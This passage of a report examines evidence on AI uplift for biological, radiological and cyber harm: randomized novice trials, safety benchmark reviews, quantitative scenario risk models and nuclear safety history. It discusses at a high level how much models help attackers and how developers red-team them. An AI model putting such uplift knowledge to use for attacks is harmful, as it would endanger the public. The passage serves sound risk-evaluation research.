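Results on individual tasks were somewhat more favorable to the models. In the cell culture task, which required keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task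 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The low completion rates made the trial much less able to detect a difference between the groups. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the other group would finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An average is also a poor measure of what unusual people can do. If one novice in 100 could do far more with a model than the rest, a group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including no such person.

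*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that wrong advice from the models also contributed to the result, which some readers had taken as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier. One task began with planning that required only a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants in the model group who requested materials as having made the right choice, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) then succeeded at the bench.

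The other 31 never had a fair attempt at the hands-on part, so their outcomes are missing even though the trial was randomized. The hands-on success rate among all 60 would be 20% if those 31 had all failed even with the right plan, and 72% if they had all succeeded. The 41% figure assumes that people who planned well were no better at the bench than people who planned badly, which seems optimistic. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so we can't use the 2025 result to estimate what novices would achieve with current models.

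### The same models at a desk and at a bench

Researchers used overlapping sets of mid-2025 models in several kinds of test, so the results can be roughly compared. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices had access to o3 in both the laboratory trial and a study of computer-based tasks.

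*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison.

| What researchers measured | Result | 95% interval |
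|---|---|---|
| o3 alone on virology troubleshooting questions | Better than 94% of experts | |
| Novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems | 4.16 times as high with models | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Novices' success on a typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | 1.42 times as likely with models | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Novices completing all three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely with models | 0.24 to 2.62 |

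The apparent benefit shrinks as the test gets closer to physical work. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, since the tasks and participants differed, and the computer study had weaknesses. Ten of its participants alternated between conditions in a fixed rather than random order, and a few found some of the published questions online. Still, the gap is large. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

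Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with access to models never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in desk-based tasks, models working alone often did better than novices working with them. People can learn to use a tool better, so a trial may underestimate how much the same model will help its users a year later.

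A newer model also shows a gap between benchmark scores and what people can do with the model's help. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a virology benchmark where experts averaged 0.221. In a trial where participants wrote virology protocols, those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and none produced a complete protocol. Participants using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, and those using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Either Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5 for this task, or the trials were too small to rank the models reliably.

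In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people for the UK's AI Security Institute, half with AI and half without. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical training. But most estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI, so those attacks could hardly measure uplift. Half the participants with AI also met refusals, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards, whereas the laboratory trial had removed some safeguards.

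It is unclear who gains most. The cyber trial is weak evidence that novices do. But according to the biosecurity review, people with some university training in biology are likely to gain more than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. If that is right, trials of complete beginners miss the group that matters most.

### A trial with two days of planning

Gupta and colleagues tested about 530 people across the four kinds of weapon. Participants had limited knowledge of the relevant science, though all except those in the nuclear test had taken at least one related course. Each played a fictional attacker and wrote a plan. The researchers divided participants into three groups for each kind of weapon.

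| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| A | Writes a plan with a search engine | Revises the plan with the AI model |
| B | Writes a plan with a search engine | Doesn't take part |
| C | Writes a plan with the AI model | Doesn't take part |

The design separates two ways in which a model might help:

generative uplift = average score of group C − average score of groups A and B on the first day

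revisionist uplift = average score of group A on the second day − its average score on the first day

Generative uplift is how much a model helps with making a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift is how much it helps with improving an existing plan. Experts scored each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing whether the model had been involved. The researchers called uplift "material" if at least one score showed a statistically significant rise of 10% or more of its scale in both comparisons.

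Only the radiological plans met that standard. In at least one domain, the two kinds of uplift were statistically significant in opposite directions, so a study that measured only one could have been misleading. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem it had found and updated its content filters. When the test was repeated, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The design lacks a group that revised its plan for a second day without the model. Suppose group A's average rises from 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, and another day with a search engine would have raised it to 4.8. The reported revisionist uplift would be 1 point, though the model had added only 0.2. Requiring both comparisons to show an effect protects against this kind of false alarm, but it increases the chance of missing a real effect. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the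 two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Gupta and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues argue against such strict corrections in safety research, where overlooking a danger does more harm than a false alarm.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the chance of success was an expert's opinion. The expert panels' lowest average rating for delivering a weapon was 23% for the radiological plans and 7% for the biological ones. The researchers based their threshold for a worrying rating on the share of known historical attempts that had led to real attacks. This gave the threshold some connection with real events, but the ratings were still predictions that no one could check against outcomes.

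### Gaps in the wider evidence

Most safety tests are much simpler than these trials. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, including tests for bias, offensive language and dangerous knowledge. They found that 81% tested only predefined risks, such as a fixed list of known tricks for getting past safeguards. Only two tested for failures nobody had anticipated.

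Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. If one model insults the user on one test question in 100 and another explains how to poison a reservoir on one in 100, they get the same score. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The scores are also often linked to harm only through several proxies, according to Yu and colleagues, so halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the damage people suffer.

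Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed uplift evaluations by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others and found small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. They recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Without the AI-alone test, researchers can't tell whether a person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. They also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. When a study finds no significant difference, they recommend testing whether the effect is small enough to dismiss, because an underpowered study can easily miss a dangerous model's effect.

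Better trials take time. The one in Cambridge required four people's full attention for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. It cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable with leading biology benchmarks. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests in between. It accepts that the plan only makes sense if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, can't take them back.

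### Ground truth for one link

Despite these limits, a randomized uplift trial can measure how access to models changes what people accomplish, which no benchmark can do. In the Cambridge trial, a machine counted the live and dead cells in each participant's dish. The researchers recorded a result for everyone by counting people who left early as failures. They assigned access to the models at random, so the comparison could not be distorted by private information, as it can be when judges decide who gets bail. The trial therefore identified the average effect of those models on those novices at those tasks. The remaining uncertainty came mostly from the small number of successes, and a larger trial would reduce it.

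The trial also corrected people's beliefs. Forecasters had expected the models to more than double the completion rate, from 12% to 27%, and METR reports that several people later lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Experts had also disagreed widely about how much a novice could do without AI. The trial measured this for one set of tasks, which gives researchers a baseline for judging how much newer models help.

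## Building a risk estimate from the steps of a scenario

A test can show that an AI system can break into protected networks, but a regulator also wants to know how many more attacks to expect and how much damage they would do. Analysts can try to estimate both with a scenario model, which splits a path to harm into steps, gives each step a probability or size, and combines these numbers. This may work even for events that have never happened, such as an AI catastrophe, because some of the steps may be common. Security companies, for example, have plenty of data on deceptive emails.

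Some AI companies have agreed to do this kind of analysis. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers four "systemic" risks, which are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. According to Jackson and colleagues, it calls for companies that sign it to carry out risk modelling and risk estimation. The Code defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk from an AI model might become real (quoted in Chin 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). Estimation then means judging how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are.

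### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers in other dangerous industries have done such calculations for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of the two standard tools, fault trees and event trees.

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backward to its causes. Suppose a hospital worries about losing its patient records to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For this to happen, an intruder has to get into the network, the alarm has to miss the intruder, and the backups have to fail. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance each year that an intruder gets in through a deceptive email and a 10% chance that one gets in through an outdated server. Either route is enough, so an OR gate joins them:

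chance of an intruder = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 28%

The other conditions must all hold, so an AND gate joins them. If the alarm misses half of all intruders and the backups fail a quarter of the time:

chance of losing the records = 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 3.5% a year

An event tree starts with an initial event and works forward. Once an intruder is inside, there is a 50% chance that the alarm sounds and the hospital only has to pay for a cleanup. There is a 37.5% chance that the alarm fails but the backups work, in which case the hospital loses a few days. In the remaining 12.5% of cases, the records are lost. Multiplying 12.5% by the 28% chance of an intrusion gives 3.5% again, but the event tree also shows the milder outcomes.

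### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI adapted these tools to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The categories they considered for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible, resemble past attacks and give AI a chance to make a difference.
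2. Split each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate every parameter for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using incident records and case studies.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks because they are cheap and allow comparisons between systems, although it considers uplift trials more comprehensive.
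5. Link the indicators to the parameters. Experts estimate what each parameter would be if a certain benchmark task were the hardest that the attackers' AI could reliably solve.
6. Combine the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each parameter from the range an expert considers plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely the yearly damage is to exceed any given amount.

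Splitting a scenario into smaller parts makes each question easier to answer and to match with a benchmark, but it can make the overall estimate less accurate. An expert who estimates how often state hackers get into a network can allow for methods that nobody has written down, whereas a model that lists each method separately leaves those out.

### A worked example

In an invented ransomware scenario without AI, 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year. To succeed, a group must get into the network (20%), gain control of more computers (50%), avoid detection (50%) and lock the files (40%). A successful attack costs the victim $1 million on average.

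expected damage = attackers × attempts × step probabilities × damage per success

100 × 20 × (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4) × $1 million = $40 million a year

The steps multiply to 2%, so 40 of the 2,000 attempts succeed.

| What AI changes | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $40 million |
| The chance of getting in rises from 20% to 40% | $80 million |
| The number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of getting in and the damage per success each rise by half | $202.5 million |

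The changes in the last row are each modest, but together they multiply the total by about five. A developer that tested only whether its AI helped people get into networks would miss most of the increase.

The more often a step already succeeds, the less AI can increase the risk estimate by improving it. Raising a step's success rate from 20% to 100% multiplies the estimate by five, while starting from 85% increases it by only 18%. To save its experts' time, SaferAI therefore doesn't ask them how AI would change steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

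### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending deceptive emails to espionage by the most capable states. It takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. Its indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

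The researchers collected human estimates in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them and then revise them. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against a small company, but each still had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten parameters at each of five levels of AI ability. They also had to give a range and reasons for each estimate. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates while playing five invented experts. One human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

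In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was for amateurs sending deceptive emails. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI increased both the number of attacks and their chance of success, and no single parameter explained the increase in every scenario.

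The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where expected damage fell. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the researchers also found that its ranges were narrower than those in the no-AI estimates, and narrower ranges can lower an average by leaving out rare, enormous losses. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $500 million, the average is about $6 million. An estimate based only on the typical attack would be $1 million, which would look like a large fall in risk even if AI changed nothing.

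The language model and the human experts both estimated the scenario with the small company. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as high. If the experts were right, the estimates for the other eight scenarios may be far too optimistic, but there is no ground truth to show whose estimates were more accurate.

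The experts were not entirely consistent either. One gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, and another estimated that a parameter would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently ignoring the starting value. In a small but more encouraging check, SaferAI secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities in a no-AI model before sending it to an expert for review, and he objected to all three. However, recognizing wrong numbers for familiar attacks is easier than predicting what criminals would do with an AI that doesn't exist yet.

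Using language models to estimate the danger of language models is also circular, which Jackson and colleagues consider a serious concern. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their study is more useful for locating disagreements, since an expert who rejects a total can point to the parameter that seems wrong.

### When the steps depend on each other

The worked example multiplied the average success rates of four steps. This is correct only if success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. But a group that is good at getting into networks is probably also good at avoiding detection.

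Suppose half of the 100 groups are skilled and half are not:

| Step | Skilled groups | Unskilled groups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Control more computers | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Avoid detection | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Lock the files | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| All four | 15.68% | 0.02% | 7.85% |

The average for each step is the same as before, but 7.85% of attempts now succeed instead of 2%. Expected damage rises from $40 million to $157 million a year, even though the number of attackers, their attempts and the cost of an attack stay the same.

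To fix this, SaferAI asks experts how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier ones have. Most groups that get in are skilled, so the right answers in the example would be 20%, 72.5%, 78% and 69%, which multiply to about 7.85%. The cyber study asks experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded, on the grounds that a failure anywhere ends the attack. That gives the right total if experts remember that all the earlier steps must have succeeded too. Experts who considered only the previous step would answer 68% and 58% for the last two, which would lower the product to about 5.7% and the total to $114 million.

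Experts' answers about different steps can also be correlated. Suppose one expert thinks AI won't change the number of attackers or their success rate, while another thinks it will triple both. A simulation that picked an expert at random separately for each step would predict four times as many successful attacks on average. One that kept each expert's answers together would predict five times as many, the average of one and nine. Murray and colleagues keep them together for this reason.

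The model omits other connections. SaferAI doesn't account for more criminals joining in as attacks become more likely to succeed. And if testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, the estimates for all the steps that rely on their tests may be too low at the same time.

An analyst could add all these connections, but their number grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. The analyst would have to estimate how strongly the parameters in each pair are related, and those estimates may be too uncertain to improve the model. Most existing models assume that the parameters are independent, which is rarely justified, according to the workshop paper.

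### Bayesian networks and thresholds

A Bayesian network represents such connections as a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to decide when a cyber risk has become intolerable.

They object to AI companies' current thresholds partly because the wording is vague. Terms such as "meaningful" and "significant" can cover a small change or a large one, and the policies often don't specify what the change is measured against. A few companies have used numerical thresholds. Magic, an AI company, set one at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs for certain operations. An early OpenAI framework proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped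 it. The thresholds are also pass-or-fail, so a small difference between two models can make one count as safe and the other as dangerous.

A network would instead give a probability for each level of risk, such as low, medium, high and intolerable, and would update those probabilities as evidence arrived. In an invented example, there is a 30% chance that a new AI system can run a whole attack alone. If it can, there is a 60% chance that yearly damage will exceed a limit the government has set. If it can't, the chance is 10%. Before any tests, the chance of exceeding the limit is:

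0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%

The developer then runs a test that 90% of capable systems and 20% of others would pass. The system passes, which raises the chance that it can run an attack alone to 66%. The chance of exceeding the limit becomes:

0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 43%

Analysts can also work backward from an outcome to its likely causes. If they had run no test but learned that damage had exceeded the limit, the chance that the system could run attacks alone would rise from 30% to 72%.

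SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network for its final calculation, so the two proposals differ mainly in what the network contains. SaferAI follows particular attacks step by step and estimates the damage. The threshold proposal connects broader facts about AI abilities, attackers and defenses, and estimates the probability that a risk has crossed a threshold. Its broader scope makes it easier to include defenders, but the network's arrows can't form a loop, so a simple network can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. Networks also become hard to fill in as they grow, because a node that depends on ten yes-or-no facts needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

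Jackson and colleagues see it as an advantage that a Bayesian network can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never occurred. This is possible only because experts supply the probabilities that the records lack. The calculation also cannot determine whether a 43% chance of exceeding the limit is acceptable, which the proposal treats as a decision for society.

### Scenarios that nobody listed

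A scenario model counts only the paths that someone thought to include. Experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower limits on total risk. That makes them useful for finding the largest known danger, but less suitable for showing that a system is safe.

A fault tree can allow for missing paths with a "leak", the probability that the accident happens in a way that isn't on the diagram. SaferAI sets the leak to zero for simplicity. In the first worked example, a 2% leak per attempt would almost double the total, from $40 million to $79 million. No data show how large the leak should be.

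But the totals aren't guaranteed lower limits, because the estimates for the listed scenarios can be too high. The cyber study assumes that attackers can get around every safeguard on an AI model and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. On the other hand, Murray and colleagues think they probably underestimate rare, very large losses. The reported total could therefore be too high or too low, even though leaving out scenarios can only lower it.

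Some accidents are also hard to draw as a chain of steps. Chin describes the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures interact in unforeseen ways and bring down a complex system. Each part seems to work as intended, so an analyst who examines one part at a time may find nothing alarming.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to find more of the missing scenarios. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. One team would regularly write detailed stories about new catastrophes, moving them from the third group to the second. Insurance underwriters would then estimate each event's probability and cost, which would help the writers decide what to explore next.

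The proposal builds on an existing practice in terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government program asked insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specified the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. No such attack had happened, but an insurer could look up which buildings and workers it covered in the affected area and estimate its losses.

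For AI, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula. If N events happen in a given period and Z is the loss from each:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Both the number of events and the size of each loss are uncertain. If underwriters expect a certain kind of AI-enabled attack once in 200 years, with an average loss of $10 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year.

The paper recommends keeping the team that writes the stories independent of the team that sets their probabilities. That seems sensible, since writers might overrate the probability of their own stories. The paper also favors stories that describe causes and possible countermeasures in detail. Detail helps an underwriter estimate the cost, but it makes the probability harder to interpret, because the chance of a bomb on a particular corner at a particular minute is practically zero. The underwriter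 has to decide how many similar attacks the story represents.

This process can add scenarios to the list, but it can't show when the list is complete. The terrorism exercise also had a better starting point than an AI version would, since bombs have exploded in cities before and their effects follow known physics. An underwriter asked about a loss of control over AI would have little comparable experience to draw on.

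### When the model itself is wrong

Even a model with a complete list of scenarios could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can change the estimate for a very unlikely catastrophe. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

Pr(X) = Pr(X | A) × Pr(A) + Pr(X | not A) × Pr(not A)

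A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only Pr(X | A), the probability if its argument is right. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is one in 1,000:

Pr(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly help.

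A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a wrong calculation. The chance that an argument is sound is then:

Pr(A) = Pr(theory adequate) × Pr(model adequate, given the theory) × Pr(calculation correct)

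If the chances are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, for example, the argument has about a 1.2% chance of being flawed. If the risk given a flawed argument is again one in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in 83,000. Calculation errors alone can cause serious failures. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another required metric ones.

One objection is that a mistake could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of an error in the reasoning behind that figure must be vastly larger.

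A second argument for safety helps if its flaws are independent of the first one's. In the one-in-a-billion example, two such arguments would both be flawed only one time in a million. If the risk when both are flawed were still one in 1,000, the overall risk would fall to about two in a billion. Two AI risk models are unlikely to be that independent, because they may use the same benchmarks and experts.

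The thousandfold correction doesn't carry over directly to AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". When an estimate is fairly high, a small chance of error hardly changes it. But AI risk models are new and largely untested, so their chance of error may not be small. The table shows invented results for a model that puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1%.

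| Chance that the model is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.009% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.73% |

Here an error could raise or lower the estimate. The overall figure depends heavily on the risk if the model is wrong, which can't be calculated from the model itself.

### Checking a model before the catastrophe

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods. The paper from the workshop of 22 experts explains why models of AI catastrophes can't be checked the same way. Validating a risk model requires comparing its predictions with outcomes, but the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. The experts didn't resolve this dilemma, though they suggested several partial checks.

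One check is sensitivity analysis, which changes an input to see how much the result moves. In the first worked example, if the average damage from an attack could be anywhere from $500,000 to $3 million, the total would range from $20 million to $120 million. If the chance of getting into a network could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, the total would range only from $30 million to $50 million. Researchers should therefore study damage first. Analysts can also check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, for instance because it leaves out a step.

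Researchers can also check individual steps. An uplift trial could measure how often novices get into a practice network with and without AI, and SaferAI hopes to record its predictions before such trials begin. Real attacks can provide evidence too. One of SaferAI's models predicts that ransomware groups will each launch many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, an increase large enough for security companies to notice. It would count against the model if no increase appeared, although better defenses could also explain this. An increase would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability, because attackers' tools and habits are changing at the same time.

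Estimates that each pass a rough check can still give a total that is far off. The worked example multiplies seven parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, four steps and the damage. If every estimate were 20% too low, each might look acceptable, but the total would be 21% of the true figure.

The workshop also recommended recording the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and how confident the analysts are in them. For example, the figure of 100 criminal groups might assume that only people who can write their own malicious software will take part. If a new AI system could write it for them, analysts could see from the record that the figure needed revising. Participants generally agreed that estimates should be updated when events like this occur, not only on a fixed schedule.

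Finally, analysts can build several models with different structures, as climate scientists do, and compare the results. One model might put the yearly damage from an AI system at $50 million and another at $500 million, yet in both, better backups might prevent more damage than staff training. A hospital choosing between backups and training could act on that agreement, though both models might share the same mistake. But a regulator that wanted to block any system expected to cause more than $100 million in damage a year would reach opposite decisions depending on which model it used.

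## Checking estimates against accidents, near misses and forecasts

Like AI risk modellers now, nuclear engineers once had to estimate the probability of a disaster without precedent, in their case one that no commercial plant had suffered. They published a number, and later events tested it as the plants kept running.

### The 1975 estimate

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked experts how likely this was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that no one "will ever know the exact magnitude of this low probability".

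The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with fault trees and event trees. About 60 people worked on it over three years under the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen. It estimates the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors expected by 1980. The stated uncertainty was a factor of five in either direction.

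Operating experience could not confirm an estimate that low. Plants of the type studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. By the rule of three, this ruled out rates above 1.5% a year, which is 300 times the study's estimate. The evidence for any lower rate came from the study's model, which combined failure rates for pumps, valves and operators.

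According to the study's executive summary, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 or more people was about as likely, across 100 plants, as a meteorite strike that killed as many in a US city.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that they could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that its error range was too narrow, but could not say by how much. The study they reviewed had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the estimate. It had also dealt inadequately with single causes that disable several safety systems at once, which lowered it.

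The group still thought the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to find weak points. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. A few days later, in the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when the interviewer asked whether the findings might be right even though nobody could measure whether they were.

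The electricity industry's research institute read the same evidence more favorably. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concludes that the estimate was most likely 12 times too high and at most four times too low.

### Three Mile Island and the problem of counting

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity reached the public.

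The 1975 study had been a good guide to what could go wrong. It had identified small leaks, human error and events that force a sudden shutdown as important sources of risk, and all three played a part at Three Mile Island. Six months before that accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation gave these risks too little attention.

The accident was harder to reconcile with the probability. US plants had run for perhaps 450 reactor-years by then. At the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. At one in 4,000, the top of the study's range, it was 11%. If the true rate was 12 times lower than the study's estimate, as the industry researchers thought most likely, the chance was only about 0.2%. The accident was therefore strong evidence against the industry researchers' estimate and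 weaker evidence against the study's.

The longer record fits the study better. US plants have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with no second core melt. The study's rate would give a 22% chance of at least one accident over that period, so a single accident is not surprising. But one event in 5,000 reactor-years is also compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate from about one in 900 to one in 200,000 per reactor-year, so the true rate is still uncertain by a factor of more than 200 after half a century of operation.

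The result also depends on what counts as an event. These figures use round numbers for reactor-years up to the mid-2020s:

| What someone counts | Events | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts at US power plants | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Major accidents worldwide, by site (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The same accidents, by reactor (three melted at Fukushima) | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
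| Core melts at US power plants with a large release of radioactivity | 0 | 5,000 | Below about 1 in 1,700 |

There is an argument for each row. Chernobyl's design was very different from the American ones, so an analyst checking the 1975 estimate might leave it out. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are hardly independent. Fuel also partly melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, near Detroit, but that was a fast breeder reactor, a type the study did not cover.

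Someone could even exclude Three Mile Island, because its molten core stayed inside the steel vessel, while the study expected a molten core to eat through the concrete floor into the ground. That would be a poor reason to call the estimate a success, but a prediction is open to such exclusions when its authors have not specified in advance what would count as a failure.

The plants have also changed. The study warned against multiplying its estimate by the number of reactors expected in 2000, because later designs would probably be safer. After 1979, operators retrained their staff and modified their equipment, so the level of risk varied over the 5,000 reactor-years.

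### Turning near misses into probabilities

A near miss is an event that completed some but not all of the steps to an accident. Near misses are much more common than accidents, and some happen before a similar accident does. In September 1977, a valve of the kind that later stuck open at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and they closed off the leak in time, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

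Lewis and colleagues had recommended that the NRC analyse such events with the methods of the 1975 study. The NRC started doing so in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the current procedure. Federal rules require plants to report certain kinds of event. Reviewers discard about 85% of the reports and examine the rest with a risk model of the plant concerned. If a reactor tripped (shut down suddenly) or lost power, they calculate:

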